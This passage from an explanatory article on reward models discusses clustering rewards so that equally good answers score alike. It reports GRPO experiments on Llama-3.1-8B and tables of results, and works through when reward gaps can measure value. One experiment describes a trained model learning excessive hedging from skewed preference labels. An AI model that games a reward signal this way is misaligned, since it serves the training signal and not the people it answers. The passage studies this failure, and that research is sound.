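| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 | 68.6 | 36.3 |

Without clustering, all four models treated more than half of the equally good pairs as different in quality. Clustering reduced that share, sometimes by a lot, and raised the average of the two new measures for every model. It also sharply lowered accuracy, because a prompt fails on accuracy if even one wrong answer is in the same cluster as a correct one. Discriminative ability, by contrast, counts each pair separately.

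To test whether the trade is worthwhile, Viswanathan and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with both raw and clustered rewards. In the first experiment, most of the preference pairs favoured following the instructions. The remaining 10% or 20% compared equally correct responses and favoured the one with hedging words such as "possibly". Because the labels on those pairs were consistent, a reward model could be expected to learn a large gap between responses that were equally good on the main task. With 20% hedging pairs, a language model trained on the raw rewards learned to hedge excessively and got worse at following instructions. Clustered rewards kept the hedging modest and preserved performance on the main task.

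The second experiment used the four existing reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on instructions, mathematics and general chat. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons with raw rewards. The results on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the language model scored 47.2% before training, show how uneven the runs were. Each entry is the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

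| Reward model | Light penalty, raw | Light penalty, clustered | Heavy penalty, raw | Heavy penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Viswanathan and colleagues report no regressions, but this means only that the error bars overlapped wherever clustering did worse. Skywork V2 fell from 51.6 to 33.4, which doesn't count as a regression because one run collapsed and made the error bar very wide. The clearest gains came with GRM and ArmoRM, the two models whose specificity had improved most. The experiments used only one language model and one training algorithm. They are good evidence that reward gaps between equally good answers can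 do harm, but weaker evidence that clustering is the right fix.

Clustering also has a drawback that these tests couldn't detect. For the Skywork models, two rewards counted as close if they differed by less than 10. The drug answers, with a gap of 0.405, would almost certainly end up in the same cluster, so training would no longer favour the right dose. Neighbouring clusters are also always one step apart, whether the lower one contains a dull summary or a dangerous dose.

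### When a gap can stand for value

There is a reasonable defence of treating reward gaps as value. If the spread is the same for every pair, evaluators share a standard, and their errors follow the same bell curve around the true value gap, larger value gaps always produce larger reward gaps. With a spread of 1, the relation is nearly proportional for moderate gaps:

| Value gap | Share choosing A | Reward gap | Reward gap divided by value gap |
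|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 0.81 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 6.61 | 2.20 |

A developer who works only with news summaries and always uses the same evaluators might come close to these conditions. They would still need a unit of value, which one pair with a known value gap could provide. They could then decide that an improvement costing 1 unit is worth having if the reward gap is above 1.67. Very lopsided splits need more care, because the ratio in the last column rises and few datasets are large enough to distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

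Even if the spread varies between pairs, rough limits on it can settle many decisions. A 60–40 split means that the value gap is 0.253 times the spread, so A is worth a cost of 1 only if the spread is above about 3.95. Someone confident that evaluators of summaries never have a spread above 2 can choose B without knowing each pair's spread. For a 99–1 split, a spread of at least 1 guarantees a value gap of at least 2.3. But if a mixture of summaries and drug answers has spreads ranging from 1 to 10, those limits are too wide to settle the 60–40 case.

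Developers can also use graded labels. A loss that requires a larger reward gap for "much better" than for "slightly better" can give the drug answers a larger gap than the summaries. The gap measures value only if evaluators use the labels for the size of the difference rather than for how sure they are, and are right, at least on average, about which response is better. Each label also has to mean the same thing for a summary as for a drug answer, and the numbers assigned to the labels have to be proportional to value. A developer who also wants to predict splits still needs a second reward model trained with the ordinary loss.
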